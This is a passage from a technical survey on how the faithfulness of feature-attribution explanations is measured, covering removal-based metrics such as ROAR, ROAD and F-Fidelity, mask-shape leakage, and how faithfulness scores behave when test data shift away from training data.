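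In 2018 tests on real photographs, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine attributions from several noisy copies of the same image, did much better.

ROAR takes a lot of computing time: Hooker and colleagues needed 540 modified datasets for their study. It also scores a method over an entire dataset, so it cannot show whether an individual explanation is faithful. If several features contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, which is why Hooker and colleagues tested several removal levels.

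Another problem with retraining, noted in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), is that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue to the answer.

### What the shape of a mask gives away

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this clue can matter, using a task in which the network must classify whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR blanks out the left side of some images and the right side of others. The retrained network can infer where the object was from the blank area. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good attribution a bad score.

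Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the altered image. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much one variable reveals about another. Rong and colleagues split the information that the altered image contains about the class into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third could offset the second, but it is zero when the mask can be worked out from the altered image, for example when every missing pixel has the same recognisable colour.

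The leak was large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the missing pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages form a system of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly.

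Rong and colleagues tested the change by ranking eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with a fixed filler colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filler. Retraining also made much less difference with the new filler. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

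Rankings from different removal orders can agree and still be wrong. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) improved scores by blurring the attribution maps. Blurring uses neither the model nor the data, so it cannot add information about how the model works. Yet it lowered accuracy after removal, which counts as a better score, in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

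Song and colleagues trace the effect to the shape of the mask. They removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs and retrained a network on the result. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle, though neither mask depended on the model. Neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so a network can reconstruct scattered gaps more easily than one large hole. Blurring an attribution map makes its high scores clump together.

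They also prove that a score can improve while an attribution loses all its information about the model. For example, suppose there are two independent binary features and the label equals the first. Replacing an attribution that puts whichever feature the model uses at the top with a rule that always puts the first feature there removes all information about the model. But ROAR with half the features removed will then always delete the first feature. The remaining feature carries no information about the label, so the rule gets a perfect score.

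The experiments show that a better ROAR or ROAD score can come from the shape of the mask, so evaluators need random masks of the same shape for comparison. They do not show that a blurred map is a worse explanation, because smoothing a noisy map can bring its ranking closer to the true one even though it discards information.

### Realistic replacements

Conditional removal goes further than ROAD. It fills each gap to fit the remaining features, which keeps the altered input close to the "manifold" of realistic inputs, so it is also called on-manifold removal. For a sentence with a gap, the evaluator fills the gap in several ways and averages the model's predictions over the completed sentences.

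Hase and colleagues compared averaging over plausible replacements with four simpler ways of removing words from the inputs to BERT and a related model: inserting the MASK placeholder, deleting the word, setting its internal representation to zero, and blocking the rest of the network from attending to it. They removed the same random words with each method and took higher accuracy as a sign that the inputs were more familiar to the model. The MASK placeholder and blocked attention did best. Accuracy with averaging was often more than 10 percentage points lower than with the best method.

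This is surprising for the method designed to produce realistic text, but the measure may partly explain it. If a language model fills the gap in "the film was ___" with "wonderful" when the original word was "dreadful", the new sentence is ordinary but no longer matches its label. Accuracy can therefore fall because of misleading replacements as well as unfamiliar ones.

A more serious problem with conditional removal is that it can make a feature the model uses look irrelevant. Suppose a model outputs x₁, and a second feature x₂ always equals x₁. When the evaluator removes x₁, conditional removal uses x₂ to fill in the same value. The output does not change, so the test scores x₁ as irrelevant, even though it is the only feature the model uses. The method also needs a separate model of the data, and it was too slow for Hase and colleagues to use during training.

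For transformers, blocking attention to the removed features takes little compute and avoids inserting replacement values. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recommends this method over fixed colours or noise for vision transformers, and notes that it is still not common practice in medical imaging.

### Training on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues' solution is Counterfactual Training. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The removals don't depend on any attribution, so, unlike in ROAR, the model can't learn a link between the shape of an explanation and the class.

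Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets, but accuracy on inputs with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points. The choice of removal method then made almost no difference.

Faithfulness scores often got worse with Counterfactual Training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LIME's comprehensiveness was 52.0 points for the ordinary model and 36.3 for the counterfactually trained one. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the metrics easier to satisfy, because they make it easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

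The drop could also have occurred because a model trained on random fragments learns to predict from whatever words remain, so it may spread its reliance over more of them. Removing a few important words would then really matter less. Both effects would lower comprehensiveness, and we cannot separate them using the scores alone.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the random seed may still influence explanations after Counterfactual Training. Developers must also adopt the method before they deploy a model, so outsiders cannot use it to evaluate explanations of an existing model.

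### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine brief extra training with a limit on how much the test may remove. They take an existing model and fine-tune it on inputs with random gaps by minimising

L = E[ℓ(f(X − M_β ⊙ X), Y)]

Here ℓ is the ordinary training loss, M_β is a random mask that marks up to a fraction β of the input's features, and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication. The subtraction therefore sets the marked features to zero. The same fine-tuned model can be used to compare all the attribution methods, whereas ROAR requires training new networks for each one.

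The evaluation uses the s highest-scoring features of an input with d features. It removes a random portion of these s features, or of the other d − s, and records how much accuracy falls:

FFid⁺ = average of 1[f(x) = y] − P(f(x⁺) = y)

FFid⁻ = average of 1[f(x) = y] − P(f(x⁻) = y)

The term 1[f(x) = y] is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. x⁺ is the input with a fraction α⁺ of the top features removed, and x⁻ is the input with a fraction α⁻ of the other features removed. A faithful attribution should have a high FFid⁺ and a low FFid⁻. Both formulas and the fine-tuning use the true label y, so they need labelled data, unlike comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

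The evaluator chooses initial fractions α₀⁺ and α₀⁻, which F-Fidelity then caps:

α⁺ = min(α₀⁺, βd/s)

α⁻ = min(α₀⁻, βd/(d − s))

This way, the test never removes more than βd features, the maximum number missing during fine-tuning. Suppose an input has 100 features, β = 0.1 and both initial fractions are 0.5. If the attribution selects 40 features, the uncapped test would remove 20 of them. The cap lowers α⁺ to 0.25, so the test removes 10. If the attribution selects only 10 features, the test removes 5 and the cap has no effect.

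To test whether F-Fidelity detects bad explanations, Zheng and colleagues took attributions from an established method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each with noise. More noise makes an explanation worse, so the correct ranking was known in advance. The researchers compared it with each metric's ranking for selections ranging from 5% to 95% of the features.

The table gives the average rank correlations for removing the top features from images. Because of how the rankings are coded, −1 is a perfect result, and a positive number means the metric tended to rank the noisier explanations as better. Fidelity is the plain metric, without fine-tuning or a cap. R-Fidelity is an earlier metric that removes a random portion of the selected features but does not fine-tune the model.

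| Images and starting attribution | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.36 | −0.54 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.09 | −0.71 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.42 | 0.54 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

For attributions from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, ROAR ranked noisier explanations above cleaner ones on both datasets. F-Fidelity ranked them correctly, or mostly correctly, in every case.

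In three of the four rows, R-Fidelity did almost as well without fine-tuning, so most of the improvement there came from removing only a random portion of the selected features. Fine-tuning and the cap made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100.

When the test instead removed features outside the selection, all four metrics had correlations of at least 0.98 with the correct order on these images, where 1 is perfect. The metrics differed more when this test used time series from a boiler. When Zheng and colleagues combined the scores for all selection sizes before ranking, the correlations were 0.22 for Fidelity, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

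However, recognising added noise is a fairly easy test. Noise breaks up the smooth areas of an attribution map, so a metric that simply gives compact masks better scores might also pass. Deciding between two reasonable attribution methods is harder, and the experiment has no known correct ranking for them.

Capping the number of removed features does not control how much information is removed with them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes this problem in language models that generate text one token at a time. Attribution methods spread their scores differently, so the usual metrics may remove more information when evaluating one method than another. The paper adjusts for the expected information loss before comparing the methods.

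### Is the scored model still the explained model?

The main objection to ROAR is that it explains one network and tests another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the features were not useful to the original network or other features contained the same information.

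Their artificial data show where this answer fails. They generated each example as

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where the label depends only on whether z is positive. The vector a is nonzero for just four features, but the random disturbance η affects all 16 through the vector d. A linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. With plenty of data, the least-squares weight of feature i is proportional to

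aᵢ − dᵢ(a·d)/(|d|² + 0.01)

For the 12 features, aᵢ is zero but the second term generally isn't, so the original model used them and removing them interfered with its calculation. The rapid fall in accuracy without retraining partly reflected this use, although Hooker and colleagues present it as a false result. ROAR instead showed that a new model could manage without those features.

Retraining can also make an important feature look unimportant. If a network relies entirely on one of two identical features, removing that feature disables the network, but a retrained network can use the copy and lose no accuracy. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that ROAR measures which features matter in a dataset more than which features matter to a particular model.

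ROAD without retraining avoids the objection because it does not change the model. Counterfactual Training avoids it if developers deploy the model they trained this way, because the explanation and the test then concern the same network.

F-Fidelity's scores are more likely to misrepresent the original model because they come from a fine-tuned copy. An evaluator could check how closely the copy's outputs match the original's on intact inputs, but the metric depends on outputs for incomplete inputs, which fine-tuning is meant to change. F-Fidelity can still compare attribution methods on equal terms, but its scores are weaker evidence about why the original model made a particular decision.

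Sridhar and colleagues offer a compromise called MCal, which leaves the original network unchanged and corrects only its outputs. MCal replaces the network's vector of class scores, z, with Wz + b. It chooses the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the intact one. MCal needs only the class scores, so it also works on models available only through an online service. On brain scans, the correction improved the sufficiency of both LIME and SHAP.

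Part of that improvement comes from MCal's training objective, which, like sufficiency, rewards predictions that survive the removal of most features. The original network is unchanged, but the attribution now explains the network and the correction together.

Whether a change of model is acceptable therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A retrained or fine-tuned model may be good enough for choosing between attribution methods or finding which features in a dataset are useful. An auditor investigating a deployed model's decision has to test that model, even if it responds oddly to missing features.

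### Validity under a stated family of interventions

Recent work has made familiarity with the altered inputs part of the definition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only with respect to a stated family of interventions, such as replacing tokens with a mask. They set two conditions. Agreement requires the attribution to predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ:

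|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the observed change in the model's score for an output token, and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution implies. Comparing them is valid only if the model was trained on the altered inputs these interventions produce, or explicitly regularised for them.

Agreement is close to infidelity, but it limits each error instead of averaging them. Validity is a new condition, and it concerns the model's training. An attribution that perfectly predicts the effect of every change to the input still fails if the model's training did not include such changes. By this standard, common uses of SHAP on an ordinary language model are unfaithful, whatever their scores.

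Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, so that removing tokens would not create unfamiliar inputs. The model is trained to fill in masked tokens, and the share masked ranges from none to all of them, so it learns to treat the mask as missing information. To measure a token's importance, the researchers replace it with the mask and record how much the output's score falls. The model performed within about 10% of the average of comparable open models, most of which used far more computing power.

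The definition settles part of the dispute between Hooker and Hase because it requires evaluators to specify which changes to the input an explanation covers. An explanation that is faithful under masking may be wrong about the effect of replacing a word with a synonym.

Even with random masks in training, however, the training data may include few inputs like those used in faithfulness tests. These tests often remove the most important tokens, and random masks seldom remove exactly that combination.

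### Removals that reroute computation

A model can also reach the same output in a different way after features are removed. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) studied this with insertion, the reverse of deletion. Insertion starts from a blank image, restores pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes confident in its original prediction. Picard and colleagues had already found that 80% of an insertion score typically builds up while the image is still highly unusual.

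Zhang and McMillan wrote an algorithm that searches directly for the pixel order with the highest insertion score. On ImageNet with ResNet50, a standard image classifier, it scored 0.849, while none of the 11 established methods they compared it with scored above 0.566. But its maps were fragmented, and its high scores depended on parts of the network that had contributed little to the original prediction, an effect Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

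To detect it, they looked at the channels in the last feature layer, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. On the intact image, they switched off one channel after another, always choosing the one that most reduced the predicted class's probability, until that probability had fallen below half its original value. They then measured insertion again with those channels switched off:

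ρ = insertion score without the channels / original insertion score

If an explanation depends on the computation behind the original prediction, ρ should be low. On ResNet50, ρ was 0.822 for the insertion-maximising algorithm and between 0.382 and 0.458 for the other methods compared. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels left scores almost unchanged, with ρ around 0.995, so the choice of channels mattered.

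A second test started from a completely black image. The algorithm could make ResNet50 predict a requested class 97.1% of the time, although the image contained no evidence for any class.

Their remedy, ClipGrad, restricts the search by blocking the part of any update that would push a unit inside the network further from its value on the intact image. With the strictest version, ρ fell to 0.422 and the black-image success rate to 0.1%. The insertion score also fell, from 0.849 to 0.590, but remained slightly above the scores of the established methods.

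Switching off channels for the channel test can itself put the network into an internal state that never occurs normally. The test also separates explanations less well in transformers. On one vision transformer, a version of the test that masks image patches gave 0.453 for the insertion-maximising algorithm and 0.467 for the established method AttnLRP, although the black-image test still exposed the algorithm. Zhang and McMillan suggest that more realistic replacements, such as ROAD's, might limit rerouting, but they tested only black, blurred and solid-colour backgrounds.

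## Faithfulness when test data differ from training data

An explanation can match a model perfectly on the training distribution P and poorly on the test distribution Q, even if the model and the explanation stay the same. In the earlier example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the black box tests the sign of x₂ and the surrogate tests the sign of x₁. Fidelity is 1 under P, where the two features are always equal, but ½ under Q if the features are independent and each is negative half the time.

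The fault is harder to detect when the shift is milder. If the features follow a normal distribution with means of zero and correlation ρ, their signs match with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 0.86 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.67 for ρ = 0.5. Fidelity can also stay high when the features are independent. If each feature is at least 0 in 90% of cases, the rules agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, although the surrogate still uses a feature that the black box ignores.

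### Choosing an explanation for the worst shift

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, ROPE (RObust Post hoc Explanations), picks the explanation that does best under the worst of a set of possible shifts. Let Δ be a set of displacement vectors, and let P_δ be the distribution that results from moving every input in P by δ. ROPE looks for

Ê = argmin_E max_{δ∈Δ} E_{x∼P_δ}[ℓ(E(x), f(x))]

where f is the black box, ℓ is a loss, and E ranges over a family of simple models, such as linear models or sets of if-then rules. Each entry of δ can be at most δ_max in size, and the absolute values of the entries can sum to at most s₀. The set therefore favours limited changes to a few features. The analyst needs no data from Q, but has to guess what kind of shift is coming.

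The inner maximum is hard to compute, so ROPE minimises an upper bound on it instead:

max_{δ∈Δ} E_{x∼P}[ℓ(E(x + δ), f(x + δ))] ≤ E_{x∼P}[max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(E(x + δ), f(x + δ))]

The left side uses one displacement for the whole dataset, while the right side uses the worst displacement for each input, so the loss on the right is at least as high.

The example with correlated features shows how far apart the two sides of the bound can be. Let x₁ = x₂ = t, where t has a standard normal distribution, and set s₀ = δ_max = 1. The worst common displacement raises x₁ by ½ and lowers x₂ by ½, so the two rules disagree whenever t lies between −½ and ½, or 38% of the time. With a separate displacement for each input, they can disagree whenever t lies between −1 and 1, or 68% of the time. The bound is loose, but either number reveals a fault that ordinary fidelity under P does not detect. Both sides are zero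 for a surrogate that uses x₂.

Moving inputs separately can also break the relationship between x₁ and x₂, whereas applying the same displacement to all of them can only change the means.

A low value of the bound implies something about individual features. Suppose the outputs are numbers, ℓ is the absolute difference, and the right-hand side is at most ε. Write eᵢ for the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then for any change c that Δ allows in feature i alone,

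E_{x∼P}|[E(x + c·eᵢ) − E(x)] − [f(x + c·eᵢ) − f(x)]| ≤ 2ε

The explanation's average error is at most ε both before and after the change, so its average error in predicting the change is at most 2ε. With ε = 0.02, for instance, the explanation would predict the effect of a rise in income on a default probability to within 0.04 on average. Perfect fidelity under P does not guarantee this, as the correlated features show. But the guarantee is of little use for a feature whose true effect is smaller than 2ε, because an explanation that omits the feature could also satisfy it.

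### Results on real shifts

In 2020, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on three datasets, each covering two places: bail decisions in two US states, school records from two districts, and health records from two Californian counties. They used data from one place to build explanations of a five-layer neural network, then measured fidelity in both. The table shows fidelity where the explanations were built, then in the other place. MUSE is an earlier method that summarises a model in rules.

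| Explanation | Bail | School | Health | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 15–19% |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 | 12–18% |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 | 21–23% |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0–3% |
| ROPE, one rule set per cluster | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 | 3–7% |

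Across all its variants, ROPE lost between 0% and 7% of its fidelity. LIME and SHAP lost between 12% and 19%. (The paper's text puts the lower end at 13%, but its own result for SHAP on the school records is 11.94%.)

The single logistic regression lost the least fidelity, but in the second state it agreed with the network on 59% of defendants, compared with 64% for LIME. For anyone using an explanation in the second state, that agreement matters more than the size of the fall. The clustered rule sets had the highest fidelity after the shift in all three datasets.

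LIME and SHAP are designed to explain single predictions, so Lakkaraju and colleagues selected a few local explanations from each method and applied the nearest one to every input. Part of the fall in faithfulness may come from using these explanations far from the inputs they were made for. However, the clustered versions of ROPE used the same number of local models in a similar way, and their faithfulness fell much less.

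### Errors that an average hides

Fidelity is an average, and a shift changes what goes into it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, divides the inputs into regions A₁, …, A_K and writes the disagreement between a surrogate g and the black box as

D_μ(g, f) = Σ_k μ(A_k) D_k(g, f)

Here μ is the distribution on which the evaluator compares the two models, and D_k is their average squared difference within region k. If a covariate shift changes only how common each region is, the D_k stay the same and only the weights change.

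Burger trained a neural network to separate two crescent-shaped classes, chose 50 points near the boundary between them, and fitted a logistic surrogate around each. The surrogates' mean squared error was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the point being explained. Burger drew the comparison points from a standard normal distribution around each explained point, so only about 4% of them fall that close, and the region the explanation is supposed to describe has little effect on the overall error.

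To judge whether an error is large, Burger compares it with the error of a reference predictor r:

skill = 1 − D_μ(g, f)/D_μ(r, f)

A skill of 1 means exact agreement with the black box, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference. When the reference was a constant probability, average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.258 near the target.

The same unevenness can occur with real data. Eshbaugh trained a network and its linear surrogate on the middle 80% of California homes by income, then tested them on the top and bottom tenths. The surrogate explained about 65% of the variance in the network's outputs on the middle group and the top tenth, but only 29% on the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network's nonlinear behaviour at low incomes. The measure may also contribute, because it divides the squared error by the variance of the network's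 outputs, so the same error gives a lower score if those outputs vary less among low-income homes.

Steady fidelity under a shift does not show that the model still works. In the top tenth, fidelity hardly changed, but the network's prediction error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, and the surrogate predicted house values better than the network did.

### How far a score can move

Some limits hold for every model and explanation method. Let s(x) be a faithfulness score between 0 and 1 for the explanation of input x, and hold the model, the method and the reference distribution R fixed. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. The average score then satisfies

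|E_{x∼Q}[s(x)] − E_{x∼P}[s(x)]| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The difference on the left is the sum of s(x)(Q(x) − P(x)) over all inputs. It reaches its maximum, TV(P, Q), when s is 1 for inputs that are more probable under Q than under P and 0 for all others. For a score that ranges from −1 to 1, such as comprehensiveness, the maximum is 2TV(P, Q).

This limit is often too loose to be useful. In the correlated example with continuous features, P puts all its probability on the line x₁ = x₂, where Q puts none. The distance between them is therefore 1, so the limit allows fidelity to fall from 1 to 0, although it only falls to ½. Comparing only the aspects of the input that affect the score gives a tighter limit. In this example, whether the two rules agree depends only on the signs of the features. P gives probability ½ to each of the two combinations with matching signs, while Q gives ¼ to each of the four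 combinations. The distance between these distributions is ½, which equals the fall in fidelity.

In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) developed this idea for machine learning in general. For a given loss and class of models, their discrepancy distance is the largest change in the expected loss between any two models in the class when the inputs move from P to Q. If the class contains both the black box and the surrogate, their disagreement cannot change by more than this distance. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the discrepancy for a bounded loss is bounded in terms of the L¹ distance, which is twice the total variation, so the discrepancy gives a more specific limit. The drawback is that a class rich enough to contain a deep network may include pairs of models whose disagreement changes a great deal.

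The data a deployed system receives can easily differ too much from its training data for these limits to be reassuring. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, examined card-fraud data in which the inputs changed over time but tests found no change in their relation to fraud. In one later period, 231 of 376 features had shifted significantly, and the cumulative distributions of the most affected feature differed by up to 0.225. The full distributions differ by at least as much as those of any single feature, so the limit cannot rule out a change of 0.225 in an average faithfulness score, or probably a much larger one. An analyst would have to score explanations on the new data to measure the actual change.

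### A small shift that does the most damage

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a limit in the other direction, by constructing a shift that must hurt. Take a region A where an explanation's loss exceeds that of the "ground-truth model" by an average of at least δ, and let ε₀ be the most by which their average losses differ under P. Now move a share λ of the probability into A:

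Q = (1 − λ)P + λP(· | A)

The total variation distance between P and Q is at most λ, but the explanation's excess loss under Q is at least λδ − ε₀.

Li's ground-truth model is the true relationship between features and outcomes, and the losses compare predictions with real outcomes. An explanation that accurately described a mistaken model would do badly by this standard. The theorem becomes a result about faithfulness if the black box f takes the place of both the ground-truth model and the outcomes. The loss of f is then zero, and the explanation's loss is simply its disagreement with f. If that disagreement averages ε under P and δ in region A, then under Q it is exactly

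(1 − λ)ε + λδ

which is at least λδ, with nothing to subtract.

For example, suppose a surrogate disagrees with the black box on 2% of inputs overall but on 60% of those in A. Region A can make up at most 3.3% of the training data, because otherwise disagreements there alone would exceed 2% of inputs. With λ = 0.25, Li's general formula gives a disagreement of at least 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.13. The exact value is 0.165, so fidelity falls from 98% to 83.5%. The total variation limit allows a drop of up to 25 points.

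Li concludes that no single explanation simpler than the model can stay faithful under every distribution. This follows because a simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs, and a shift can always move more of the data there. But the theorem describes the worst case, and a shift away from A would raise fidelity. Li also argues that the ground-truth model remains robust because its own loss changes by at most λB, where B is the largest possible loss. Since δ cannot exceed B, this bound is at least as large as λδ, so the theorem does not show that the model stays accurate while the explanation fails.

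Reporting fidelity separately for each hospital, age group or income band helps evaluators find regions like A in advance. They can then see which changes in the population would lower fidelity, which they cannot tell from the overall 98%.

### Text classifiers outside their training domain

Under the limits described so far, a faithfulness score can fall or rise when test data differ from training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected it to fall. They fine-tuned BERT on one of six review datasets, then tested it on that dataset and two others without retraining. SST (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (film reviews) and Yelp (business reviews) have positive and negative labels. The other three datasets contain Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, and also have a neutral label.

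They scored random attributions and five attribution methods: attention weights, attention weights multiplied by their gradients ("scaled attention"), the input multiplied by its gradient, Integrated Gradients, and DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation in the network with its activation on a reference input. Their versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency run from 0 to 1, are reversed or rescaled so that higher is better, and are averaged over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

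The models became less accurate in the new domains, but many of the faithfulness scores went up. The table shows the comprehensiveness of DeepLift for the model trained on Yelp. F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test data | F1 | DeepLift | Random words | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.33 |
| SST | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.24 |
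| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 1.21 |

DeepLift's score rose from 0.16 to 0.21 and 0.23, but the score for random words rose by the same amounts, so DeepLift's lead stayed at 0.04. The rise came from something that affects all attributions of this model, good or bad.

The pattern holds beyond Yelp. Five methods, six models and two new domains for each model give 60 comparisons with the original domain. Raw comprehensiveness was higher in the new domain in 41 of them and lower in 17. Subtracting the random score from each turns this apparent improvement into a slight decline, with comprehensiveness higher in 21, lower in 31 and equal in 8, to the two decimals that Chrysostomou and Aletras report. Sufficiency showed less of a paradox, since even its raw score was higher in the new domain in only 21 of the 60 comparisons.

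Some methods did no better than chance. When the model trained on instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.27 for random words, 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention. Only scaled attention beat random words in every case. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the raw increases misleading and recommend trusting a method in a new domain only if it outperforms random attributions there.

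Their advice doesn't specify how to make the comparison. In the Yelp table, the lead stays constant if the evaluator subtracts the random score but shrinks if the evaluator divides by it. Subtraction is right if the new domain adds a fixed amount to every score, and division is right if it multiplies every score by a fixed factor. Nobody knows which assumption is more accurate in general, so it is safer to report the random score itself.

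Later studies divide each faithfulness score by the score of a random baseline. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, trained BERT on older texts and tested eight attribution methods on newer ones. Faithfulness scores rose for some methods and fell for others, although the team had expected them to fall along with accuracy. Scaled attention again did best. On Yelp reviews it scored more than 2.16 times the random baseline in every period, while LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP did not beat the baseline. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses the same ratio.

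Not every study found rising scores. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) followed Chrysostomou and Aletras's set-up and reports higher sufficiency and comprehensiveness in the original domain for every dataset except Yelp. The surprising increase may therefore depend a good deal on how the model was trained.

### Image classifiers and falling scores

For images, by contrast, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) report that insertion and deletion scores dropped by up to 40% outside the training distribution. In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, they studied methods that explain a prediction by choosing a small set of image regions.

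Their detailed results are more mixed than that summary suggests. The table shows results for one existing method on a classifier for CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Higher scores are better for insertion, which restores regions to a blank image, and lower scores are better for deletion, which removes regions from the original image.

| Test images | Insertion | Change | Deletion | Change |
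|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds (training domain) | 0.725 | | 0.0272 | |
| Other North American birds | 0.523 | −28% | 0.0170 | −38% |
| CUB birds with noise and distortion | 0.368 | −49% | 0.0176 | −35% |
| Objects other than animals | 0.311 | −57% | 0.0256 | −6% |

Insertion fell by more than 40% in two of the three cases, which suggests that the explanations became less faithful. Deletion also fell, which suggests the opposite, because lower deletion scores are better.

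A simpler explanation is that the classifier became less confident. Both metrics average the model's probability for its predicted class, so both fall if that probability is lower on every version of an image. On the other North American birds, the two scores fell by roughly similar proportions, which fits this explanation. On objects other than animals, insertion fell by more than half while deletion hardly changed, so lower confidence cannot fully explain those results.

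Random rankings of the regions would have helped separate the two causes, but Gupta and colleagues did not include them. Their own method, which favours regions where the model's gradients stay steady when noise is added to its weights, raised the insertion score on the other North American birds from 0.523 to 0.556. This kind of comparison between two methods on the same images is much easier to interpret than a comparison of one method across different images.

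### Why the same kind of shift can raise or lower a score

Confidence alone might account for much of the difference between text and images. Chrysostomou and Aletras divide the fall in probability from removing the selected words r by the fall from blanking out the entire text:

normalised comprehensiveness = (f(x) − f(x without r)) / (f(x) − f(blank))

Suppose the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.8 without the selected words and 0.5 on a blank. The score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. In a new domain the same three probabilities might be 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Removing the words still lowers the probability by 0.1, but the score doubles to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The smaller denominator also raises the score for random words. Insertion has no such denominator, and its curve normally climbs towards the probability on the intact image, so lower confidence lowers the score. The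 same loss of confidence could therefore raise the text score and lower the image score, although neither study tested this directly.

Other metrics are even more sensitive to confidence. In *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020) used the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), after masking the top features. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.5 scores 4.6, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 scores 1.4. The total variation bound does not apply to this metric because it has no upper limit. They found that their method, which estimates the model's loss with and without each feature, beat LIME and SHAP under changes in correlation and variance. Because all the methods were tested on the same shifted data, the metric's sensitivity to confidence affects that ranking less than it would affect a comparison of scores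 before and after the shift.

The mix of inputs also changes. SST consists of single sentences, whereas a film or business review can repeat its verdict many times. Deleting random words from a short sentence has a good chance of removing the only word that reveals the sentiment. Consistent with this, the random score for the model trained on IMDB rose from 0.16 on IMDB to 0.27 on SST. But length can't be the only cause, because the random score for the model trained on SST also rose, from 0.19 on SST to 0.23 on the longer IMDB reviews.

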